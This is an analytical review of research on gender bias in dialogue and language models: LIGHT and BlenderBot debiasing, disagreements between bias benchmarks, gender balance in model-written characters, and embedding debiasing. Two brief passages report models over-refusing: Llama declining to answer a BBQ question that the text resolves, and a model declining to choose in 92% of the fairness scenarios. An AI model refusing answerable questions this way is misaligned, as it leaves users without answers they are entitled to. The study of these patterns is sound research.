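A drop in measured bias does not prove that a method works, because the method may have changed only the words that the measure counts. Dinan and colleagues compared several methods on LIGHT, and Smith and Williams did the same on BlenderBot. In both experiments, the best method depended on the test.

### Five models trained on LIGHT

Dinan and colleagues trained a baseline model on the original LIGHT dialogues, three models with one remedy each (CDA, the 507 new dialogues or bias control), and a fifth with all three. Each model wrote the next reply in the conversations in LIGHT's test set. The table covers two of the four groups of conversations, those where the crowdworker's own reply had no gendered words and those where it had only female ones. It also includes the model before any training on LIGHT.

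| Model | Gendered words, none in human reply | Male share, none in human reply | Gendered words, female in human reply | Male share, female in human reply | Word overlap, all replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit only | 2.18% | 74% | 2.81% | 53% | 10.57% |
| Baseline | 2.37% | 88% | 2.44% | 78% | 11.42% |
| CDA | 0.88% | 71% | 1.20% | 56% | 11.62% |
| New dialogues | 2.76% | 82% | 4.59% | 72% | 10.44% |
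| Bias control | 0.14% | 69% | 4.80% | 3% | 11.38% |
| All three | 0.14% | 64% | 5.84% | 7% | 11.99% |

Word overlap, or F1, is twice the number of words that the model's reply shares with the crowdworker's, divided by the total number of words in the two replies. It is a weak measure of quality because a conversation can continue in many sensible ways. In the conversation with Abigail, the baseline's reply that it is both Abigail and the king shares 5 words with the crowdworker's compliment on her name and scores 38%. The combined model's reply that it was the queen's daughter makes more sense but scores only 20%, because the shared words are just *I* and *the*.

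Dinan and colleagues write that each method improves on the baseline in gendered words, male share and word overlap, but their figures for the model trained on the new dialogues don't support this. It used more gendered words than the baseline and had a lower overlap. Bias control left the overlap almost unchanged.

They also call the combined model the best, but that depends on the target. In their chart they treat a male share of 50% as ideal, while in the text they praise the models that come closest to the crowdworkers. Where the crowdworkers used only female words, the combined model's male share of 7% is closer to the crowdworkers' 0%, but CDA's 56% is closer to 50%.

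### Models that knew the answer

The two models with bias control had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers gave them the tag that matched the crowdworker's reply. The other models had to infer from the conversation whether to mention a man, a woman, both or neither.

Without this help, the combined model loses its lead. When the researchers used the neutral tag for every reply, its word overlap fell from 11.99% to 11.61%, almost the same as the 11.62% of the CDA model, which needs no tag. When they used the tag for both genders on every reply, it fell to 9.79%, the lowest in the table.

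Combining the four groups of conversations gives rough totals for the whole test set, assuming that replies in each group are about equally long.

| Writer of the replies | Male words per 10,000 | Female words per 10,000 | Male share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 127 | 46 | 74% |
| Reddit only | 188 | 67 | 74% |
| Baseline | 243 | 33 | 88% |
| CDA | 72 | 34 | 68% |
| New dialogues | 267 | 55 | 83% |
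| Bias control, matching tags | 171 | 51 | 77% |
| All three, matching tags | 205 | 68 | 75% |
| All three, neutral tag | 12 | 6 | 67% |

These totals cover every conversation, so they are better evidence of amplification than the 78% that Dinan and colleagues emphasise. The baseline's male share was about 14 percentage points higher than the crowdworkers'. The Reddit model matched the crowdworkers' share before fine-tuning, so the extra skew appeared during training on LIGHT.

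CDA removed about 70% of the baseline's male words but added hardly any female ones. This is surprising, because CDA adds many female words to the training data. It possibly happens because decoding searches for the most probable reply. If a model gives *king* a probability of 40% and *friend* 30%, it will write *king*. After CDA, it may give *king* and *queen* 20% each, so it will write *friend* instead. CDA would therefore do little for a developer who wants more women in the game, even though it improved the male share.

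The new dialogues added both female and male words. With matching tags, the combined model used the most female words of all, and its male share was close to the crowdworkers'. The model largely stopped amplifying LIGHT's skew but still reproduced it.

A male share of 50% may be the wrong target for these conversations. The researchers also tested a model fine-tuned on ConvAI2, where male and female words are equally common, and about 71% of the gendered words it produced were male. Many of the conversations are presumably about kings, so a sensible reply will often mention the king again.

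### Word lists, insults and human judges

Bias control uses word lists to assign its tags and to compute its score, so any mistake in the lists affects both training and testing. The lists for the tags include adjectives as well as nouns. For example, Dinan and colleagues put a crowdworker's reply, "You are sweet!", in the female-only group, so *sweet* must count as a female word.

The baseline called the other character a brave man, and the combined model, given the female tag, said "brave woman". The printed conversation doesn't reveal the character's gender, but the second reply scores better on the measure. A model could score equally well by calling more people sweet.

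The researchers also ran a classifier for offensive language, which does not depend on these lists. It flagged 14.25% of the baseline's replies, 13.0% of the crowdworkers' and 10.37% of the combined model's. The combined model's replies were less offensive, but this may have little to do with gender. In one example, a character threatens to slit somebody's throat. In the baseline's reply, the other character threatens to kill the attacker first, while in the combined model's reply, that character claims to be only trying to protect the king. Dinan and colleagues do not report the rate for each remedy separately, so we can't tell which one lowered the rate.

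For the human evaluation, they collected 100 conversations between crowdworkers and each of two models, the baseline and the combined model. Evaluators compared pairs of conversations and found it significantly harder to guess the speaker's gender from the combined model's replies. They also found the two models about equally engaging. The engagement result is the best evidence in the paper that the treatment did not make conversations dull, although a test of this size could miss a small drop in engagement.

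The result for gender is less impressive, because the combined model used the neutral tag throughout. Its replies contained about one-fifteenth as many gendered words as the baseline's, so the evaluators had few clues to the speaker's gender. Hiding a character's gender isn't always desirable either. Players should be able to tell that a queen is a woman, preferably without stereotypes. A better test would give both models the same female characters and ask evaluators what these women do and want. It should also include the CDA model, which might have done just as well without tags.

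### Five treatments for BlenderBot

Smith and Williams provide a stronger comparison, because they tested their models in several ways and included a control. In their simplest method, name scrambling, they replaced the name in the opening line of each BlenderBot self-chat with a random one from their list, then fine-tuned the chatbot on the result. A conversation that began with Danielle and turned to shopping might now begin with Josh, so the name no longer helps the chatbot predict the topic. For the control, they fine-tuned BlenderBot on its self-chats without applying any debiasing method.

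The table compares name scrambling with two kinds of tag and two kinds of unlikelihood training, which penalises overused words. The first two columns show how many percentage points above 50% the gender classifier's accuracy was when the first speaker gave a name or a self-description. To measure the gap in word use, the researchers sorted each model's vocabulary into six groups, from the words most overused after women's names to those most overused after men's, and combined the imbalances into one number. The last column shows how far the model's preference for the more stereotyped sentence exceeded 50% on StereoSet, a collection of sentence pairs. Zero is ideal in every column.

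| Model | Bias with names | Bias with descriptions | Gap in word use | Stereotyped sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BlenderBot | 1.40 | 2.92 | 0.098 | 13.8 |
| Control | 1.10 | 2.47 | 0.103 | 8.4 |
| Name scrambling | 0.15 | 2.32 | 0.035 | 6.7 |
| Tags from the gender classifier | 0.89 | 2.85 | 0.215 | 8.1 |
| Tags from word overuse | 0.12 | 1.75 | 0.150 | 6.7 |
| Unlikelihood, single words | 1.10 | 1.99 | 0.108 | 6.3 |
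| Unlikelihood, whole replies | 0.34 | 1.26 | 0.074 | 9.8 |

Name scrambling almost eliminated bias in the first column, but that test used the same list of names as the training. The chatbot had learned to ignore names but still reacted to the word *woman*, so when the test used speakers' descriptions of themselves instead of names, bias fell only from 2.92 to 2.32. The control reached 2.47 without any remedy, so scrambling itself may account for just 0.15 of the 0.60-point drop.

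Part of the control's improvement may come from how the models generated replies. The original BlenderBot used beam search and had to write at least 20 tokens per reply, while the control and all the treated models took the most likely next token each time and could stop earlier. This difference cannot explain the control's lower score on StereoSet, where a model only rates existing sentences, so extra training on the chatbot's own conversations must also have changed it. The fairest comparison for the treated models is therefore with the control, and relative to the control, the single-word version of unlikelihood training had no effect on bias with names.

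Unlikelihood training on whole replies worked best with self-descriptions. It had the worst StereoSet score of the treated models, but the test used only 497 sentence pairs, so chance could easily shift a score by two points. It also produced offensive language most often, though in only 0.35% of utterances.

The tags from the gender classifier reduced bias with names only slightly and more than doubled the gap in word use. This was surprising, because the method used the same classifier for training and measurement, which should have favoured it. Smith and Williams suggest that controlled generation is a roundabout method, since the model must first learn which features of a conversation go with each tag.

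Crowdworkers also compared self-chats by three of the treated models with self-chats by the original model. They chose which speaker they would rather talk to at length and which sounded more human, judging the speaker who gave a name separately from the other speaker. The table shows how often they chose the treated model. Each figure is based on at least 400 comparisons.

| Treated model | Preferred, named speaker | Preferred, other speaker | More human, named speaker | More human, other speaker |
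|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name scrambling | 53% | 54% | 48% | 51% |
| Tags from word overuse | 56% | 53% | 53% | 55% |
| Unlikelihood, whole replies | 49% | 51% | 44% | 47% |

Only the two highest figures and the lowest one differ significantly from 50%. The tags therefore seem to have made BlenderBot slightly more pleasant, while unlikelihood training made it sound a little less human. Smith and Williams also checked whether the judges' politics affected their ratings, by asking how much they agreed with statements about equality between groups. The judges most and least in favour of equality gave fairly similar ratings.

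### Do bias measures agree?

*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) compared bias in word embeddings with bias in programs that use those embeddings. It tested hundreds of models and found no correlation that held across tasks and languages, so developers can't simply use whichever measure is easiest to compute. If male and female words form less distinct clusters after debiasing, as they did after name swapping, that is weak evidence that a model behaves more fairly.

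*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) reasonably objects that most of these comparisons paired measures of different biases. A test about careers need not agree with one about insults. But choosing matching material can also make measures seem to agree more than they do. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), a measure of bias inside a model accounted for 57% of the variation in how biased differently treated models were on a task with biographies, but 2.5% when the researchers took the internal measurement on another dataset. *Debiasing isn't enough!* (2022) likewise reports weak and inconsistent correlations across 28 models, 21 of them debiased.

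Newer tests of chatbot bias disagree even when researchers match the tests' content. In *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025) ranked five models for gender and nationality bias using a question-answering test called BBQ, a language model as judge, and a program that rates how positive a reply is. For nationality, Llama 3.1 8B ranked last on BBQ but second with the judge.

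One BBQ question shows how this can happen. Somebody took a British friend and an Iranian friend to an event and wishes only the Iranian had come, because the other was rude to everyone. Asked who was a rude guest, Llama replied that the question could not be answered. BBQ counts this as wrong, since the text points to the British friend. The mistake looks more like excessive caution or poor reading than prejudice. A separate problem is that the judge, Llama 3.1 70B, was one of the five models under test, so it graded its own answers.

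Five models are too few to establish a general pattern, but a much larger comparison supports the doubts about BBQ. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. BBQ accuracy agreed more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias, so a developer could raise the score by improving a model's reading comprehension. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report for new commercial models.

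The form of a question can affect how much bias a model shows. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) gave 19 open-weight models the same material in two forms, asking, for example, whether a school should hire Mary, or whether it should hire Mary or James. In one set of scenarios about who should receive an advantage, Llama 3.1 70B treated women and men almost equally when asked about each separately. When it had to choose between them, it favoured the woman about 89% of the time if instructed to reason step by step, and about 62% of the time without that instruction.

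When the researchers let Llama decline to choose, it declined in 92% of these cases, but it still favoured women about two to one in the rest. Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that declining is a poor sign of fairness. That is a little harsh for a chatbot that answers questions, since a model that usually declines will rarely make a biased choice, but it is a good warning for a model that writes stories, which has to decide who characters such as the blacksmith are.

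The study most relevant to game characters is *Bias in Language Models*, in which Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) tested seven models for links between gender and occupation. They compared short artificial tests, such as how likely a model is to continue "accountant is" with a male word, with three realistic tasks, in which the models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to do a certain job, descriptions of imaginary users, and exercises for English learners. The model that was least biased on the short tests was no more likely than one picked at random to be the least biased on the realistic tasks.

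Results on the realistic tasks barely agreed with each other either, so a model's low bias in bedtime stories poorly predicts its bias in personas. These estimates are rough because they come from seven models, but other research has found a similar mismatch. *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which concerns Nepali culture, reports that a model's agreement with a stereotype poorly predicts whether the model reproduces it when completing a text. Developers of a fantasy game should therefore test the model on fantasy dialogue.

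### A checklist for developers

Before running any test, a developer should train a control model with the same amount of extra training but no remedy, and generate its replies with the same settings. The check itself should then cover five things:

1. Use at least one measure that played no part in training. If word lists determined the tags, ask people to compare the characters, or use a classifier that learned from other data.
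2. Signal gender in ways that the remedy did not cover. After training with swapped titles and pronouns, for example, test characters who mention a beard or a pregnancy, or whose names were not in the training data.
3. Add a different kind of measure. Besides counting words, have the model play the same roles as men and as women in whole scenes, and record who gives orders, who cleans and who solves the problem.
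4. Check the quality of the replies. A chatbot that answers everything with the same polite sentence is perfectly even-handed, so people should judge whether the conversation is still interesting and fits the character.
5. Test groups that the remedy did not target, including combinations such as Black women.

BlenderBot passed a test of this last kind. Name scrambling reduced the gender classifier's score for names common among white, Black, Hispanic and Asian Americans alike. Smith and Williams also compared word use across eight combinations of gender and race or ethnicity. The gap fell from 0.145 to 0.043 with name scrambling but rose to 0.254 in the control. They chose not to train a race classifier because others could misuse it.

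Other remedies have had worse side effects. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) reports that reducing one kind of bias in language models sometimes reduced others and sometimes made them worse. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) cites earlier machine learning research in which improving fairness for one characteristic reduced it for others in 57.5% of scenarios on average. Those systems were not chatbots, so the rate may not carry over, but it is high enough to justify testing for racial and religious bias after treating a chatbot for gender bias.

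## When language models write the characters

Crowdworkers invented the characters in LIGHT. Developers can now generate personas, game characters and whole training dialogues with a language model, and when they do, the gender balance depends on the model and the prompt.

LIGHT's own developers reported the first evidence that a model would reproduce the dataset's gender skew. For *Generating Interactive Worlds with Text*, they trained a model to build new game worlds by choosing which of LIGHT's locations belong next to each other and which characters belong in each. They generated 5,000 worlds and noted in a footnote, without giving figures, that LIGHT has more male than female characters and that the worlds reflect this.

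This model placed the highest-scoring characters from an existing cast, and about 35% of that cast never appeared in any of the 5,000 worlds. The researchers think very specific characters score lower, so the model picks "priestess" over "an old, wizened priestess". The king's quarters appeared in 34% of the worlds, more than any other location. Placing the most typical characters could make a gender skew worse. Comparing the male share of the placed characters with that of the original cast would show whether it did.

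Bias in such a tool can also reach worlds that people design. Of the designers given the model's suggestions, 80% said they often picked from them.

*Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) describes a marketing corpus of 1,031,732 model-written personas, based on descriptions from four public persona datasets, including ones from Nvidia and Tencent. About 53% of the personas are women, 44% are men and 3% are non-binary. Language models also write characters for children's stories. *Neutrality Bites* notes that some parents read to their children from Gemini Storybook, a Google tool that writes ten-page illustrated tales.

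### How often women and men appear

Language models now write about women more often than men when they write about people at work. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to write the opening of a story about a character with a given occupation and to include the character's full name. They collected 75 stories from each model for each of 106 occupations. The main character was a woman in roughly 65% to more than 80% of the stories, depending on the model. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men did so in only five.

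GPT-2 XL, a much older model, wrote about men in 82% of its stories. Chen and colleagues think the reversal may come from fine-tuning on human examples and preferences. GPT-2 XL's training text was also different, so this comparison alone is weak evidence. Gadhia and colleagues' audit of OLMo 3 supports the explanation better, because the same model wrote about women more often after fine-tuning.

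Models differ a great deal in how many women they write. Gnadt, Thulke and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked eight models to describe a fictional person in German. Six prompts gave no hint of gender, and each model answered each of these about 334 times. Another 457 prompts contained a stereotypical detail, such as working on a construction site. The last column of the table shows how often the person's gender matched that stereotype; 50% would mean no leaning either way.

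| Model | Women, prompts without a hint | Gender matches the stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 93% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 60% |
| Euro | 70% | 68% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 64% |
| Uncensored | 38% | 58% |
| Occiglot | 29% | 60% |
| Sauerkraut | 29% | 64% |
| Mistral Nemo | 28% | 63% |

The share of women ranges from 28% to 93% across models, while the match with stereotypes stays between 58% and 68%. The number of women a model writes is therefore almost no guide to how stereotyped they are. Claude 3 Haiku wrote few men, but 79% of those in the second set of prompts had a stereotypically male detail, while only 59% of its women had a stereotypically female one.

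### When a story can leave gender open

Chen and colleagues asked for a full name, which usually reveals a gender, but a story about a talking animal can leave the animal's gender unstated. *Neutrality Bites* had six models continue a line in which an animal announces that it must go somewhere, such as a river or a kitchen. The study varied the animal, the place and the randomness of the output, and classified the pronouns in each story. For comparison, 1,327 readers of the online magazine *The Pudding* had continued an almost identical line about the river.

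| Writer | Female | Male | Neutral or no pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 13.4% | 39.8% | 46.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | 34.3% | 62.0% |
| OLMo 3 | 3.2% | 11.5% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.8% | 40.2% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.8% | 65.2% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% | 62.7% | 35.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.2% | 27.9% | 71.9% |

The researchers write that the models were six times less likely than people to make the animal female, but this compares model stories set in four places with human stories set only at the river. In the models' river stories, 2.8% of the animals were female, so the fairer figure is about five times. Male animals were also somewhat rarer in these stories, at 31.6%, than in the human ones. The models wrote eleven male animals for every female one, while people wrote three, the same ratio as the crowdworkers who invented new characters for LIGHT.

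Melanie Walsh, the senior author, suggests in a University of Washington release (2026) that companies use neutral wording to avoid gender bias in ambiguous cases. This is plausible, but *it* is also the usual English pronoun for an animal, and people used neutral wording in nearly half of their stories. *They* referred to an animal in only two of the 23,800 generated stories. Running the same test on a model before and after fine-tuning would show how much of the neutrality comes from its developers.

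GPT-4o was tested in both experiments, and it made most of the characters with jobs female but almost none of the animals. The researchers had expected model developers to have addressed gender bias in occupations, such as doctor and flight attendant, but not in animals, such as bears. If they are right, a fantasy game written with such a model could have many female blacksmiths and no female dragons. The game's developers would have to count the genders of human and animal characters separately.

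Non-binary characters may not appear unless the prompt asks for them. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT write 40 stories about "a person" in situations such as buying a car or applying for jobs. ChatGPT called the character *she* in 22 stories and *he* in 15, and used no pronoun in the other three. It consistently used *they* when the prompt specified a non-binary person.

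Something similar seems to happen with race. *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (2026) cites earlier research finding that stories with no stated identity often left out minority groups or gave them subordinate roles. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), an audit of personas for 41 occupations, reports that four models produced far fewer multiracial people than American labour statistics record.

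### What the characters do and feel

Adding women to every occupation can leave the stereotypes in place. Suppose the share of women among a model's characters rises from 90% to 99% for nurses and from 10% to 45% for carpenters. Its nurses are still more likely than its carpenters to be women.

Chen and colleagues found this pattern when they ranked the 106 occupations by their share of men. They compared each model's ranking with others using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Agreement ranged from 0.46 to 0.74 with a 2003 survey of which jobs people associate with men and women, and from 0.34 to 0.66 with the American workforce. Every model's ranking was closer to the stereotypes than to the workforce, though only by 0.03 to 0.12.

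Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026), in *When LLMs Imagine People*, looked for such links in 120,000 personas from 12 models. They asked for 20 diverse user profiles at a time, each with a gender, an occupation, a main interest and several other attributes. To measure how closely two attributes go together, they used Cramér's V:

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n \cdot \min(k-1,\, r-1)}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of personas, and $k$ and $r are the numbers of categories in the two attributes, such as three genders and ten occupations. The quantity $\chi^2$ measures how far the counts are from what they would be if the attributes were unrelated. For example, a model might write 50 female personas, with 40 nurses and 10 engineers, and 50 male personas, with 10 nurses and 40 engineers. If gender and occupation were unrelated, each of the four groups would have 25 personas. Each count is off by 15,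 so $\chi^2$ is $4 \times 15^2/25 = 36$, and V is $\sqrt{36/100} = 0.6$.

Cao and colleagues then rescaled V so that values above 1 count as "very high" bias. The table shows the results for successive OpenAI models.

| Model | Gender and occupation | Gender and interest | Gender and education | Gender and social class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
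| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Women and men in these personas had fairly similar education and class, but different jobs and hobbies. Men were more often in technical and manual work, and women in care and creative work. Non-binary personas had the narrowest range of jobs, mostly in design or computing. The label "very high" overstates the link, since it can apply to a V of only 0.29. V also counts links that go against stereotypes, so a model that made all its engineers women and all its nurses men would score as badly as one that did the reverse.

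Differences in the wording of stories are smaller and harder to interpret. For *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) had 16 models write bedtime stories for a son or a daughter, and kept 62,873 of them. They varied the family's country of origin and the person telling the story, but used the same combinations for sons and daughters. Stories for sons had 8.5% more words about agency, such as achieving and deciding, than stories for daughters, and 6.7% fewer about communion, meaning warmth and relationships. They also had 14% fewer words for sociability and 19% more for assertiveness.

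In a 150-word story, the gap in agency words is less than half a word, too small for a parent to notice. But the gap was in the same direction for all 15 models with enough usable stories, although Mistral 7B's was small enough that it could be due to chance. The difference might add up for children who hear a story every night, but the study did not test effects on children.

The word counts are also better at measuring warmth than action. Three people compared 50 pairs of stories, and their judgements of warmth correlated with the counts at 0.67. The correlation was 0.25 for agency and 0.04 for problem-solving, and neither was clearly different from zero. It is therefore too early to say that the heroes of the boys' stories do more.

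A character's personality can affect the wording more than its gender does. Kumar, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi*, told six models to write as Indian workers, for example a teacher drafting a lesson plan. They varied the worker's gender, occupation and personality, and collected 23,400 texts. They scored each sentence by comparing its embedding $\mathbf{s}$ with two averages, one from sentences with stereotypically male words such as *decisive* and one from sentences with stereotypically female words such as *empathetic*:

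$$\text{bias}(s) = \cos(\mathbf{s}, \mathbf{c}_{\text{male}}) - \cos(\mathbf{s}, \mathbf{c}_{\text{female}})$$

The cosine is higher when two embeddings point in more similar directions, so a positive score means more male wording. Each text received the score of its most extreme sentence, so one strongly male sentence can outweigh seven mildly female ones.

Manipulative and callous personalities shifted the texts toward male wording. In the detailed results, agreeableness, honesty and conscientiousness did so by similar amounts, although the abstract contrasts the manipulative and callous traits with socially desirable ones. Openness and emotionality shifted the texts toward female wording. Hindi texts started out with more male wording in five of the six models, but personality changed them less.

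Kumar and colleagues describe the shifts toward male wording as an increase in gender bias. That may be right for a male character, but a ruthless female merchant would also get a more male score, even though she contradicts the stereotype. Game developers can still use the finding, because a cast of schemers and warriors will probably sound male whatever the characters' pronouns are.

Readers notice things that these scores don't capture. Gaba and colleagues showed some of ChatGPT's stories to nine non-binary or transgender people, eight women and eight men. Stories about non-binary people often revolved around being non-binary, even when the character was only buying a car, which one story called "a reflection of their fluid identity". A woman said that such characters are "just non-binary, not a mythical creature", and non-binary and transgender readers found this focus on identity condescending.

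Women also objected to female characters who were emotional, hesitant or shy. Several men thought the same stories were fine, and none found them offensive. An all-male review panel might therefore have approved them. GPT-3.5 wrote the stories in February 2024, so current chatbots may do better. But in a more recent informal test, *He's tinkering in his shed while she cries in the kitchen*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) gave 112 story prompts to four chatbots and report that men still got plans and ambitions while women got emotions and caring roles.

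### Auditing a model instead of a corpus

An auditor can count every character in LIGHT, but a language model has no fixed cast. Its share of women has to be estimated from a sample, and small samples are misleading. If the true share is $p$, the share in $n$ independent stories will typically be off by about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If the true share of women is 50%, the share measured from 40 stories has a standard error of 8 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points for 1,000 stories. The 22 women and 15 men in ChatGPT's stories about "a person" are thus consistent with a model that writes equal numbers of both. Word choice also varies between runs. Muthukumarana and colleagues generated their full set of stories five times, and GPT-4.1 used slightly more agency words for sons in some rounds and slightly fewer in others.

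Collecting more answers to one prompt does not correct a bias that the prompt itself introduces. German has two common nouns for a human being, the grammatically feminine *die Person* and the masculine *der Mensch*. Neither specifies whether the person is a woman or a man, but GPT-4o mini's characters matched the noun's grammatical gender 80% of the time. An auditor who used only one noun would have reached the wrong conclusion about the model.

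The test should also request characters the way the game will. Cao and colleagues asked for 20 "diverse" profiles at once, so a model could balance the women and men within each list. If a game requests one guard whenever a player reaches a gate, the model has no list to balance and might return a man every time.

Bias can differ between versions and sizes of a model. OpenAI's GPT-4o made 40% of its animals male, while the later GPT-5.1 made 65% male. In the persona audit, GPT-5 tied gender to occupation more closely than GPT-4 did. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* found that stories by larger models matched the stereotypes known from psychology more closely. All these models now have successors, so developers should test the model they use rather than rely on the published figures.

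Auditors should report neutral characters separately and give the ratio of male to female characters among the rest. Otherwise, the fact that 85% of OLMo 3's animals were neutral could hide that it wrote more than three males for every female among the others. People still need to read some of the stories, because when Muthukumarana and colleagues had a language model judge their 50 pairs of stories, it agreed only weakly with the three reviewers.

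### Which older remedies still work

Asking a model to be fair did not reliably reduce bias in hiring decisions. For personas, Cao and colleagues added an instruction to represent diverse people and avoid stereotypes, but it did not significantly reduce any of the 16 links they measured, such as the one between gender and occupation.

Quotas are more promising, and easier to apply to models than to crowdworkers. ChatGPT used the requested pronouns in all 40 of its stories about men and all 40 about women. A program could therefore pick a gender at random for each guard, merchant or ruler and include it in the prompt. Discarding surplus characters also wastes little money, whereas LIGHT's researchers had to pay people to write male characters they did not want.

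However, stating a gender can change the rest of the character, as the bedtime stories and the non-binary car buyer show. It may be better to have the model write the persona first, with placeholders for the name and pronouns, and let a program fill in the gender afterwards. This automates Rennick and colleagues' advice to game writers and avoids the pronoun errors of counterfactual data augmentation. The developer would still have to check for details that fit only one gender, such as beards and pregnancies.

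Changing a model's activations is less certain to work for stories. Muthukumarana and colleagues could tell from the activations of a small Llama model whether a prompt mentioned a son or a daughter. But when they swapped these activations between the two prompts at three layers, the number of agency and communion words changed no more than it did after random changes of the same size.

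## What the fixes leave untouched

Even if a developer balances every gendered word in a dialogue dataset, a model trained on it can still associate nurses with women. The clearest evidence comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words.

### Associations that survive debiasing

By 2018, researchers had two methods that seemed to remove gender from embeddings. Both measured a word's gender bias by its position along a line from *she* to *he*:

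$$\text{bias}(w) = \vec{w} \cdot (\vec{he} - \vec{she})$$

Here $\vec{w}$ is the word's embedding. A positive result means the word is closer to *he*, a negative one means it is closer to *she*, and zero means it is equally close to both. The first method changes existing embeddings so that words such as *nurse*, which are not gendered by definition, score zero. The second trains new embeddings with most of the information about gender in the last number of each, which the developer then leaves out.

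Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, argue that both methods mostly hide the bias. Suppose each word has only two numbers, one for its position between *she* and *he* and one for its closeness to care work. *Nurse* is (−0.6, 0.8), *caregiver* is (−0.5, 0.9), *captain* is (0.6, 0.1) and *plumber* is (0.5, 0.2). Setting the first number to zero removes all the bias the formula can measure. But *nurse* is still close to *caregiver* and far from *captain*, so a program that links caregivers with women can easily do the same with nurses.

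Gonen and Goldberg found this pattern in real embeddings. They took the 1,000 words that had been most biased before treatment, half male and half female, and had an algorithm sort them into two groups by similarity alone. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words to recognise whether a word had leaned male or female, and tested it on 4,000 others. They then checked whether professions that had leaned male still had many formerly male words as neighbours.

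| | First method, before | After | Second method, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words whose group matches their former gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation for professions | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

The best reply is that some of these groups would exist without any prejudice. The words that leaned most strongly female include *bra* and *breastfeeding*, and those that leaned male include *teammates*. An algorithm that sorts words by subject would separate clothing from sport even if nobody held a stereotype about either. This reply is less convincing for *receptionist*, *hairdresser* and *captain*, which also stayed grouped with words that had leaned toward the same gender.

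It is also uncertain how much harm the remaining groups do, since Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no consistent link between bias in embeddings and bias in the programs that use them. Gonen and Goldberg suggest that a program that screens job applications could favour men without any information about gender, because the wording of a CV would supply enough hints.

The embedding regularisation that Liu and colleagues applied to their chatbot probably has the same weakness. It makes the embeddings of *he* and *she* more similar but does not separate *nurse* from *caregiver*. The chatbot may therefore still reply differently to someone who mentions breastfeeding than to someone who mentions teammates, even if it now treats the pronouns alike.

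### Extra reasoning before an acceptable answer

Most chatbots now avoid openly stereotyped answers, so researchers have turned to indirect tests. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* introduced a test that doesn't require access to a model's embeddings. In this test, the model matches names such as Julia and Ben with words such as *home* and *work*. Models that avoid open bias still tend to make the stereotyped match.

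In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (2025; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026), Lee and Lai adapted the Implicit Association Test to measure how much work a model does before it answers. In the original test, people sort faces and words using two keys, and they are usually slower when Black faces share a key with pleasant words than when white faces do. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, so Lee and Lai counted the tokens in those steps instead of measuring time.

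Lee and Lai ran ten tests on five models, with twenty wordings of each question, in which the model only had to follow an instruction in the prompt. In one test, they listed men's and women's names along with words about careers and family. They told the model always to put men with career and women with family, then asked where "Steve" belongs. In other prompts they reversed the rule, so the correct answer for Steve was *family*.

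Four of the models (o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 8B) wrote significantly more reasoning in most of the tests when the rule went against the usual association. For o3-mini, the average difference was 53%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the reverse in all six tests about race or gender. It often discussed bias in its reasoning and sometimes mentioned the test by name. Lee and Lai think its safety training is the likely cause, but could not work out how this produced the reversal.

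In *When AI Hesitates*, Lai (2026) describes the models as slower with information that defies stereotypes, "just like humans". That is true of four of the five models, but the description may suggest more prejudice than the test can show. All five models also wrote more when the rule paired flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones, so longer reasoning seems to indicate that a pairing is unusual. Extra reasoning about a surprising instruction does not mistreat anyone if the model then follows it.

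Psychologists also disagree about what the human test measures. Dolan (2026) reports in *New study challenges the core assumption* that, in an analysis of about 109,000 test sessions, people's caution affected their scores more than their automatic associations did. Extra reasoning may help language models, since Apsel and Jones (2026) report in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* that it reduces some implicit biases.

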